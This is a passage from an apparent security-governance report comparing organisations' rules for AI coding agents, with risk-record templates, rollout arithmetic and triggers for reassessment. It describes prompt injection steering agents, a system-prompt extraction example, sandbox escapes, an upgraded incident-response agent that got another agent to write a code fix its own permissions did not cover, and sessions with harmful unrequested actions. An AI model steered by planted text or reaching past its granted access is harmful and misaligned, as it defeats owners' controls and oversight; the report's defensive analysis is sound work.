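IronCore Labs, which sells data protection software, lets developers give an outside company's agent a whole repository only if the code is already public, according to Walsh's *AI Coding Agents*. For private code, developers may ask about errors and small snippets, or use models that IronCore runs itself. Agents may not push to protected branches, take part in deployment or access production databases directly.

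IronCore gives its engineers a version of Claude Code with custom settings that block the most dangerous commands and require approval for every push. However, the tool only reminds developers of the main rule, which is to use a private model when the code isn't public.

Walsh partly justifies the policy with the court order against OpenAI, which he says made "zero retention" settings unsafe. That claim is too broad, because the order exempted zero-retention API customers. His other reason is that IronCore has confidentiality agreements with customers and needs to know whose data was exposed after a breach. That is much harder once copies exist in prompts, logs and memory files at another company.

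The repository rule keeps private code away from the provider but protects less against planted instructions. Public projects often accept issues from strangers, so IronCore allows agents to work freely where hostile text is most likely. Under the policy, staff must forbid agents from reading key folders but don't have to use a sandbox. An agent working on public code could therefore find a key to private code on the same laptop. Walsh expects some uses to need full sandboxes later.

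The *Generative AI Usage Policy* from the University of Cambridge's IT team takes almost the opposite approach to self-hosted models, banning them unless a group of technical leads approves. This is because some model files can run code when they load and the university hasn't vetted the software that runs them. Developers may use Claude Code and GitLab Duo through the university's enterprise licences. Cambridge is more concerned about unsafe software entering the organisation than about data leaving it, which is IronCore's main worry. A company needs someone to vet any models it runs itself and a contract it trusts with any outside provider it uses.

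Cambridge's strictest rule is that an agent must not be able to reach a production secret by any route. Production secrets include any credential or session that can read production data, change production or read another production secret. A test database copied from production is also covered if it still holds personal data. Keeping the key in a proxy doesn't satisfy the rule, because the agent can still use it. Switching a command-line tool to a test project doesn't either, because the agent can switch back. The policy says an enterprise contract covers what the vendor does with data, "not what the agent does with a credential".

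The Cambridge policy covers all three layers, but some more fully than others. It permits only trusted MCP servers and warns that text on web pages can manipulate an agent, but it doesn't restrict which web pages or issues an agent can read. It also doesn't require a sandbox. A company that adopted both Cambridge's rule on credentials and HMCTS's container rule would protect the machine layer better than either organisation's policy does.

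SparkFabrik, a company that builds software for clients, does more to enforce its rules. Its document *Security* describes central Claude Code settings that stop the agent from reading secret files and that developers can't override. Any additional plugin, skill or MCP server needs approval first.

The table compares these decisions. An entry such as "not covered" refers to the published rules, and an organisation may have other controls.

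| Organisation | What it allows | Provider | Machine | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | Listed products; some only in sandboxes | Detailed | Exclusion files; sandboxes for pilots | Mentions poisoned rules files |
| Home Office | Tools on its register | Left to the register and other policies | No limits specific to agents | Not covered |
| Defra | Claude Code, after checks | Detailed | Permission prompts | Covered only in the newer toolkit |
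| Ministry of Justice (draft) | Five tools | Configuration planned | Configuration planned | Standard prompts |
| HMCTS | Agents in containers | Assume prompts may be retained | Detailed | Not covered |
| IronCore | Outside agents on public code | Detailed | Blocked commands; no required sandbox | Warns about injected memory |
| Cambridge | Claude Code and GitLab Duo | Enterprise licences | Detailed on credentials | Trusted MCP servers; a warning |
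| SparkFabrik | Claude Code with central settings | Commercial plans | Enforced file and command rules | Approval of skills, plugins and MCP servers |

Organisations give the provider the most consistent attention, probably because their lawyers and buyers already know how to assess a supplier. They give the prompt layer the least. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can follow. An assistant passes a security review that includes the vendor's certificates and some test prompts. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its whole system prompt in a casual conversation.

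### Common forms of conditional approval

Most of these organisations allow some uses of an agent and forbid others. The conditions they attach fall into a few types.

| Approval depends on | Example | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sensitivity | Cambridge allows credentials only for environments with synthetic or public data. | Nobody knows that a test database contains real customers. |
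| Repository | IronCore allows outside agents to read whole repositories only if they are public. | The laptop also holds keys to private repositories. |
| Autonomy | Maryland treats agents as riskier than code completion. | An update changes the default mode. |
| Environment | HMCTS requires a container. | A developer runs the agent outside it. |
| Stage of rollout | The NCSC suggests starting in office hours. | A quiet trial period gives false confidence. |

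How well a condition on data works depends on how well the organisation knows its data, so Cambridge tells developers to assume that data is sensitive if they aren't certain. A condition on the repository is easier to check, because a repository is either public or private, but the condition has to limit the agent's credentials as well as the folder where the agent starts.

The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose controls. It distinguishes between people approving each action, people watching and able to intervene, and no human review. For the leap-day bug, the company could let the agent edit and test freely in the container but require a person to approve the merge. An organisation also has to enforce any condition it sets on the environment, for example through device management.

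Clients can add conditions too. The *AI usage guidance* of dxw, a digital agency, gives a client's restrictions priority over the agency's own rules. It also requires staff to be familiar with the lethal trifecta.

IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that the June 2026 edition of the Australian government's Information Security Manual applies its software development controls equally to people and AI, which avoids a separate rule for each new tool. These controls cover the code that agents produce, but an organisation still has to decide which suppliers may receive its code and what the agent can access while it works.

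### Starting with a small group

A staged rollout limits how many people and systems a mistake can affect. According to the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), the UK government made 2,500 licences available from November 2024 to February 2025 to find out whether the tools helped teams work better, and collected data through surveys and telemetry. The Government Digital Service's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) then offered public bodies a limited number of licences for up to six months. Six months is long enough to learn whether developers like a tool, but moving to the next stage also requires a separate security test.

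The NCSC suggests that an organisation first run its agents when staff are there to watch them, then extend the hours to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Maryland can require a proof of concept before it approves a high-risk or novel system.

In the invented case with 50 developers, a small trial would reduce the risk of a breach but probably wouldn't show how the agent handles hostile text. Suppose five of the developers use the agent for three months. At four sessions each per day over 60 working days, they would run 1,200 sessions. If one session in 10,000 includes hostile text, the expected number of hostile sessions is 0.12, and there is an 89% chance that the trial includes none. The chance of a breach during the trial is about 0.2%, compared with 2.4% if all 50 developers had started together.

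Limiting the trial to a small group has therefore cut the company's exposure by a factor of ten, but three months without an incident provide almost no evidence about attacks. The company should plant test instructions during the trial to check that the containment holds and that the alerts reach someone. Ordinary use is better for finding common problems, such as a developer who keeps leaving the container because the tests don't run in it. If that happens often, the company should fix the container before the next group starts.

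### ISACA's four phases and the 36% figure

A blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes a four-phase approach:

1. **Discovery.** The organisation uses network logs, scans of staff computers and developer surveys to find out which AI tools people already use, and repeats this every quarter.
2. **Classification.** It puts each tool in a green, yellow or red tier. Staff may use green tools freely and yellow tools with controls, and the organisation blocks red ones.
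3. **Layered controls.** Some controls prevent leaks, for instance by stopping a key before it reaches an AI service. Others detect unusual activity or respond to it, for instance by replacing an exposed key automatically.
4. **Continuous monitoring.** It reassesses the tools every quarter and checks whether the controls work.

Discovery is the most useful addition, because an approval process that starts with a request form misses tools nobody requested. The tiers are less useful for agents because they depend on the data a tool handles and the vendor's security. An agent that works only on public code and comes from a good vendor can therefore be rated green, or "use freely". IronCore's repository rule has the same weakness. The post also reports that 15–20% of the tools in a typical assessment need blocking and 30–40% need monitoring, which leaves 40–55% undecided and in need of further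 evaluation.

ISACA says the framework "has demonstrated a 36% reduction in remediation time while maintaining developer productivity". Remediation time is how long an organisation takes to fix a security problem after finding it. The post names no organisation, gives no sample size or starting figure, and doesn't explain how productivity was measured. Later, it gives the reduction as 30–40% across unnamed organisations.

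The post credits the improvement to software that automatically sends each security finding to the right person. Suppose a finding used to wait 10 days in a queue and then take 15 days to fix. Cutting the wait to one day reduces the total from 25 days to 16, or by exactly 36%, even though the repair takes as long as before and nobody has assessed a coding agent. The improvement could plausibly come from better ticket handling, but it isn't evidence that the four phases lead to better decisions about agents or prevent incidents.

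To support the broader claim, ISACA would need to publish remediation times from before and after the change, and compare them with those of similar teams that automated their tickets but didn't adopt the rest of the framework.

### Strict limits or quick approval

The case for strict limits rests mainly on expert judgement. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies think organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the agencies want a named person to be accountable for deploying an agent and for the access it receives. The NCSC's interim advice followed several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. These incidents show that the danger is real, but organisations can't tell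 from them how much a particular limit reduces it.

*AI Insights* also makes the opposing argument, that slow approval drives staff to unapproved tools. ISACA goes further and says total bans work for "about a week", but gives no source. It also cites unidentified research suggesting that 38% of workers admit to sharing confidential information with AI tools without authorisation. That figure doesn't separate workers whose employers banned the tools from those whose employers had no rule.

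According to ISACA's post, Samsung had three data leaks within twenty days of allowing employees to use ChatGPT, and banned AI tools afterwards. The leaks are evidence against allowing AI tools without effective controls, but they don't show what would have happened under a ban.

The Ministry of Justice's experience is more relevant to coding. Its developers adopted tools on their own while it had no agreed list, which suggests that they don't wait for a central decision. The ministry also sees a high likelihood that teams will keep using unapproved tools, even though its plan includes an approved list. But the draft doesn't mention an earlier ban, so it can't show how many people would have obeyed one.

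Demand for an approved tool can grow quickly. *Building Defra's software development profession for the AI age* (Watson, 2026) reports that the number of active users among Defra's developers has risen 11-fold since October 2025, after the department invested in GitHub Copilot and training. Chat and agent interactions rose from 780 to more than 10,000 a month. Some of these developers may have switched from personal accounts, and others may never have used an assistant before. To distinguish between the two groups, Defra would need to know how much unapproved use there was before and after the investment.

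None of these sources compares similar organisations with strict and permissive rules, so the share of developers who would ignore a ban remains a guess. An organisation could collect some evidence itself by counting connections to AI providers from unapproved tools for a month before and a month after it offers an approved agent. The count would miss connections from personal devices, so the organisation should also survey developers anonymously.

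An organisation can set strict conditions and still approve a tool quickly. HMCTS publishes an example container that a team can start from, whereas the Ministry of Justice's draft lets teams choose freely between tools whose security configuration the ministry hasn't confirmed. A company could immediately approve one restricted arrangement, such as a disposable container with public code and no company credentials, which developers could use while the company assesses requests for wider access. Some developers will still turn to personal accounts if the arrangement is too restrictive for their work, so the company should set a date for deciding on wider access and keep to it.

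## Recording the assessment and knowing when to repeat it

Suppose the head of billing accepts the three remaining risks until the end of the year, on condition that a second colleague reviews every change to how the program calculates invoices. In November a new security manager asks whether that decision still holds. The people who made it remember that the agent ran in a container and passed its tests, but not which version or settings they tested. The Ministry of Justice had a similar problem across a whole department in June 2026, when it had no standard configuration for its assistants.

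### What the record has to contain

The security manager needs enough detail to repeat the tests and to spot anything that has changed since.

| Item | What to write down | Why a later reader needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product and version | The exact version of the harness, and whether developers use it in the terminal, an editor or a browser | Reports of flaws apply to particular versions. |
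| Model | The exact model version, not a general name such as "best" | A different model may behave differently. |
| Plan | The account type, the route to the model and the retention terms | Terms and default settings differ between plans. |
| Permission mode | The starting mode, the modes developers can switch to, and any rules that let commands run without approval | The name of the mode alone can mislead. |
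| Environment | Where the agent runs, and which credentials, addresses, tools and other agents it can reach | Every estimate of impact depends on this. |
| Data and text | The data the agent may process, and who can write the text it reads | A new source of text can open a new route for attack. |
| Evidence | Each test, its date, the version tested and the result | Old evidence may not apply to the current product. |
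| Residual risk | A figure or rating for each layer and for the whole, with its range | The reader can see which estimate to revise. |
| Conditions | Each condition, its owner and how to check it | Someone has to notice when a condition lapses. |
| Decision | Who accepted the risk, when, and when the approval expires | Without an expiry date, an old approval stays in force by default. |

Evidence can go out of date within weeks. The comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, the Codex mode already had a newer version. An assessor who recorded only the success rates could not tell from the record that the results were for an older version.

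The record should describe the permission mode in similar detail. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any other command. "Manual mode" would therefore be a poor description of the way many developers work. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the developer switches to another mode. The assessor should collect the rules from developers' machines as well as the central settings.

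Clinton advises organisations to write down one definition of untrusted content that they can use for each later decision. Otherwise, two assessors may classify the same package documentation differently.

### Two existing templates

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for recording risks, their scores and the actions to treat them. The *GenAI Risk Assessment Template* is a short form used at the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), a UK research body. It suits a coding team better because it covers how people will review and test generated code. The table compares the form with the toolkit's guidance, which describes the workbook and lists questions for identifying risks.

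| Item | Toolkit guidance | STFC template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product and version | Recommends an inventory of models | Names of tools |
| Model | Asks which model the team chose and why | No field |
| Plan | Asks about contract and licence terms | Privacy policies |
| Permission mode | Not mentioned | No field |
| Environment | General questions about security in deployment | Planned integrations |
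| Data and text | Asks what data the model takes in and where it comes from | Classification; personal data; licensing |
| Evidence | Asks how the team tests and monitors the system | Procedures for review and testing, but no results or dates |
| Residual risk | Likelihood × impact; treatment should bring the risk within the organisation's appetite | Likelihood × impact, with no separate score after mitigation |
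| Conditions | Treatment actions | Mitigation strategy |
| Owner | Every risk needs a visible owner | Lead developer, theme leader and department head |
| Expiry | Reassess "as required", for example after a model update | Approval date only |

Neither document is designed specifically for agents. Both mainly cover the information a project uses or shares, but a coding agent can also reach information that nobody meant to share. The STFC template assigns the level "Low" to a model that isn't used in production and receives no production information. A developer could truthfully choose that level even if the agent's terminal could open the live database. To use either document for a coding agent, a company would need to add the access inventory, the permission mode, who writes the text the agent reads, a residual risk for each layer, and an expiry date.

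In the invented case with 50 developers, the 9% yearly chance of theft by planted instructions scores 2 for likelihood in the toolkit. The £200,000 loss is on the boundary between impact levels 3 and 4, so likelihood times impact is either 6 or 8. Both are "Medium" in the STFC template. But the template's examples rate any use involving confidential information as "High", and that would include private source code. The template has no rule for which rating takes priority. An assessor should use the higher one and note the disagreement, because a later reader who sees only "Medium" won't know the ratings conflicted.

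The STFC template also includes a question that the three layers don't cover, about whether generated code might reproduce copyrighted or licensed material and how the team will check. This is more a legal risk than a security risk, but the question is worth keeping because the same people usually have to approve both. Under the toolkit, a company can use its existing risk register instead of the workbook if people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners.

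### A completed record

Here is a short record for the 50 developers. The company, people, decision and test dates, and results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Use | 50 developers fix bugs and write tests in six listed repositories. |
| Product and version | Claude Code 2.1.205, in the terminal only. We test ordinary updates before release and install urgent security fixes within two days. |
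| Model | Claude Opus 5. The attached settings file contains the exact version name. |
| Plan | Claude for Enterprise, bought directly from Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed zero data retention in writing on 24 August 2026. |
| Permission mode | Auto, set centrally by us. Developers can switch modes, so the figures below don't rely on it. |
| Environment | A container on company laptops, behind a firewall that allows only listed addresses. It holds no production credentials, and no MCP servers or other agents are connected. |
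| Data allowed | Source code from the six repositories and invented customer records. |
| Text from outsiders | Issues, packages and package documentation. |
| Evidence | 1 September: the container and firewall passed all seven limit tests. 3 September: planted instructions steered the agent in 4 of 20 runs. Both tests used the version and model above. |
| Provider risk | A 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes our data. This is a guess. |
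| Prompt risk | A 62% chance a year that an outsider's text steers at least one session. |
| Machine risk | We assume that containment fails in 10% of successful attacks. |
| Overall risk of a breach | About 11% a year, or between 3% and 62% if our estimate of hostile text is wrong by a factor of ten. Theft of one project would cost about £200,000. We have not yet estimated the cost of a breach at the provider. Confidence is low. |
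| Not included above | Accidents and flawed code. The build pipeline's record covers the code; accidents have their own entry in the risk register. |
| Conditions | Device management keeps the agent in the container (IT manager). A colleague approves each change to instruction files (lead developers). The security manager counts hostile text in the logs every month. |
| How to stop it | The security team blocks the agent's route to Anthropic. A practice run on 4 September took 12 minutes. |
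| Author and challenger | A. Novak, lead developer; J. Owen, internal audit. |
| Decision | R. Patel, head of engineering, allowed this use on conditions on 14 September 2026. The approval expires on 14 December 2026, or earlier if an event on the attached list occurs. |

The three layer figures measure different things, so a reader shouldn't rank them. The 62% is a yearly chance that something goes wrong, while the 10% is the share of those attacks that would get past the next protection. The 10% stays in the record even though the container and firewall passed every test, because no skilled attacker took part in the tests.

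The entry on stopping the agent follows Clinton's advice to plan this before an incident. In Claude Cowork, an administrator can disconnect every user's connectors at once, remove access from particular groups, or turn off write actions in one connector. Other products have different controls. A company can use a practice run to check whether its own method works and who has the necessary access overnight.

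### Author, challenger and risk owner

The person who knows the project best usually writes the assessment, and this is often a developer who wants to use the agent. That person can describe the repositories and credentials accurately but has a reason to be optimistic about the risk. The toolkit recommends that people independent of the project carry out tests, partly to counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, which is the reluctance to give up something after putting a lot of work into it.

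The STFC template requires the submitter's name and approval from a theme leader and a department head. The two approvers may manage the project and want it to finish on time, so a challenger from security, internal audit or another team would be more independent. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives a similar role to audit and risk assurance committees. It suggests they ask whether the organisation is clear about why it uses AI, what risks it must manage, and how it ensures responsible adoption.

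For a coding agent, the challenger should also check facts. A useful way to do this is to choose a few entries, repeat a test, recalculate the likelihood and compare a developer's settings with the record. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), includes a four-point scale for judging the answers. The answer "We have tested this" scores 1, while the top score requires evidence, a control, an owner and something the team has learned. CDDO publishes the model alongside material it describes as still under development, so the scale is a suggestion rather than settled government policy.

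Checking a small sample of machines can miss unsafe setups. If five of the 50 developers run the agent outside the container, a challenger who inspects five laptops at random has only a 42% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspecting ten raises the chance to 69%. It is better to collect the settings from all 50 with a script and have the challenger check that the script works.

The risk owner decides after reading both the assessment and the challenger's objections. In the invented case, Owen objected that the frequency of hostile text was a guess, and Patel responded by shortening the approval period and adding a monthly count. If a small company can find only two people for this, the assessment's author shouldn't also accept the risk. In a larger company, a board could track the total across teams. *AI governance*, an archived UK government guidance page, recommends either a dedicated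 board or AI expertise on an existing one.

### Events that should reopen the assessment

According to the toolkit, an AI system has no "final version" that an organisation can validate once. An expiry date on the assessment deals with slow changes, but some events call for an immediate check.

| Event | What to check again | What to do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model | Whether it stays within scope, how it responds to planted text, and which new actions appear in the logs | Keep the old model if possible, or start with a few developers. |
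| A changed default or a new harness version | All settings against the record, then the tests of the machine's limits | Keep the recorded setting or version, unless the update fixes an urgent flaw. |
| A new tool, skill file or agent connection | What the agent can now reach and whose text it now reads | Leave it disconnected. |
| New terms or a new subprocessor | The provider assessment | Stop sending the affected data if the terms already apply and aren't acceptable. |
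| An incident at the company or a supplier | Every protection on the route involved | Pause the affected use. |
| A published flaw | Whether it affects the recorded version and whether another control blocks it | Install the fix, or pause if there isn't one. |
| More developers, a new project or a new risk owner | The likelihood, the impact and the acceptance | Keep to the approved scope; get the new owner's decision. |

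CDDO has a more detailed procedure for changes to a model. It distinguishes five kinds of change: a change to prompts or configuration, retraining, a new version of the organisation's own model, a change by the supplier, and an update to the information the system consults. The response depends on the system's risk tier. When a supplier changes a model, the team notifies the owner if the system is in the lowest tier, but if it is in the highest, the team halts the service until the senior owner signs off.

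It also has a rule against "silent updates" and a "presumption to pause" after any supplier's change. The presumption doesn't quite match the table, in which the lowest tier requires only a notification, so a company would have to decide which to follow. A more important gap for coding agents is that the supplier of a harness can change a default setting without changing the model, while CDDO treats configuration changes as the team's own and supplier changes as changes to the model.

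CDDO's security rule calls for a pause after any flaw with a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) on the route to the model. That could often stop a coding agent, given how many sandbox escapes and skipped prompts Plaskett found in three products. If a fix is available, installing it the same day usually makes more sense than waiting for a full reassessment. The company can then repeat the tests the update might affect.

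### A new model with the same permissions

Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to handle routine work during a security incident, such as opening a chat channel and preparing a report. Its three tools let it read production logs that contained no personal data, use Slack, and draft a document. His team concluded that the agent took in no untrusted text, could write only new documents and messages, and left a record of every action. The worst outcome the team could think of was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel.

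In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause in an error trace before any human arrived. Its reasoning logs show that it considered fixing the problem itself. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write the fix. That agent opened a pull request, which a person reviewed before it went into production.

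Clinton sees the case as confirming that controls should limit access. He also notes that the controls held, and he says the worst case is now an uploaded code change containing a line from the production logs. His account supports both points, but it is a single case described by the company that built the agent, and it doesn't show how often upgrades have this effect.

The inventory also has to include what other agents can do in response to a message. In this case, "Can send Slack messages" was true before and after the upgrade, but a message can become a code change if another agent acts on it. If the coding agent was already in Slack when the team assessed the first agent, the route existed from the start and the old model hadn't used it. If the coding agent was added later, the team should have reopened the assessment then.

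The company with 50 developers could check a new model by running the same tasks on the old and new models and comparing the commands, network addresses and messages in the logs. A few test runs could easily miss unusual behaviour. If the new model does something unexpected in one session in 50, ten runs have only an 18% chance of showing it. The company could therefore also give the new model to five developers for a five-day week and look for kinds of action that the old logs don't contain. At four sessions a day each, they would produce 100 sessions, which raises the chance to 87%. Somebody has to read the logs for this to work, because unexpected behaviour may do no damage that would set off an alarm, as happened with the incident-response agent.

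### A default that changed in August

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, and it became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The mode remained optional for the time being on Enterprise plans, through the API and on cloud hosts. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default applies to them.

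Two companies with the same product, model and plan could therefore have had different permission modes on 14 August. If an administrator had set the old manual default centrally, nothing changed. If the company had inherited that default, new sessions started in auto mode unless developers had chosen their own default, and those developers might have received a prompt inviting them to switch. So the record should state whether the company set or inherited each value. A central default only determines how a session starts, and developers can usually switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, so administrators who don't want auto mode at all have to disable it separately.

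A changed default can also lower the risk. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model graded the harm, the accounts had all opted in to data use, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work. A company could reasonably approve the new default after checking it, but it would still need to correct the record and any conditions that depend on the old mode.

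### Whether a quarterly review is enough

Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't govern systems that change faster than the organisation can document new risks. For example, a company on the Team plan that reviewed its register on 30 June and 30 September would have discovered August's change to the default 47 days late. With 50 developers and about 33 working days in that period, about 6,600 sessions would have run under conditions the register didn't describe. Rehberger published an attack on auto mode on 26 August, and the company wouldn't have assessed it until the same review, 35 days later.

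But a quarterly review could have prevented the first problem. Auto mode already existed as a preview on 31 March, and a careful reviewer could have locked the permission mode in the central settings then or in June, so that August's change of default had no effect. Clinton's own case also weakens his claim. Nobody had updated a register before the incident-response agent asked for a fix, yet the limits on its access and the human review of the code still worked.

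His claim is more convincing about what a company can't fix in advance, such as a new model's behaviour, a supplier's terms or a newly published attack. A quarterly review finds such an event about six weeks late on average, if events are spread evenly over the quarter. The best arrangement is probably a list of events that trigger an immediate check, with a quarterly review for anything the list misses. CDDO combines the two for its highest-risk services, but offers no evidence of how well this works.

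### How much of the review to automate

Clinton proposes automating the slow register, possibly with an agent that takes part in the security review. People without an engineering background built the agents that Anthropic's compliance teams already use on suppliers' paperwork. Clinton gives no figures for the time saved or the changes missed, but much of this work is tedious and people are likely to put it off.

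Much of this checking doesn't need a language model. Each night, an ordinary program can compare the version, model, permission mode, approved addresses and list of MCP servers on every laptop with the record, and open a ticket if anything differs. It gives the same result for the same input, and prompt injection doesn't work on it. An agent is more useful for documents, such as a twelve-page change to a supplier's terms, where the relevant sentence could be anywhere.

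The text that agent reads is untrusted because the supplier writes it, and a hidden instruction could make the agent report that nothing important has changed. An agent built on one supplier's model may also be a poor judge of that supplier's terms. The agent should therefore not be able to change the record or the settings, and a person should read the original wording of any change it flags.

Automation can also recreate approval fatigue. A risk owner who receives five revised scores a day may start accepting them as automatically as users approve commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they notice danger. It still supports sending the risk owner one clear proposal, with the changed entries and the new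 total, instead of many small updates.

Clinton insists that only people with the authority to accept a risk may accept it. A company can apply this by letting its automated checks reopen an assessment or pause a use, but never renew an approval or lower a rating. A false alarm then takes up an hour of somebody's time. If the checks miss a change, the old approval stays in force until it expires, so a company should set shorter approvals if it has less trust in its checks.
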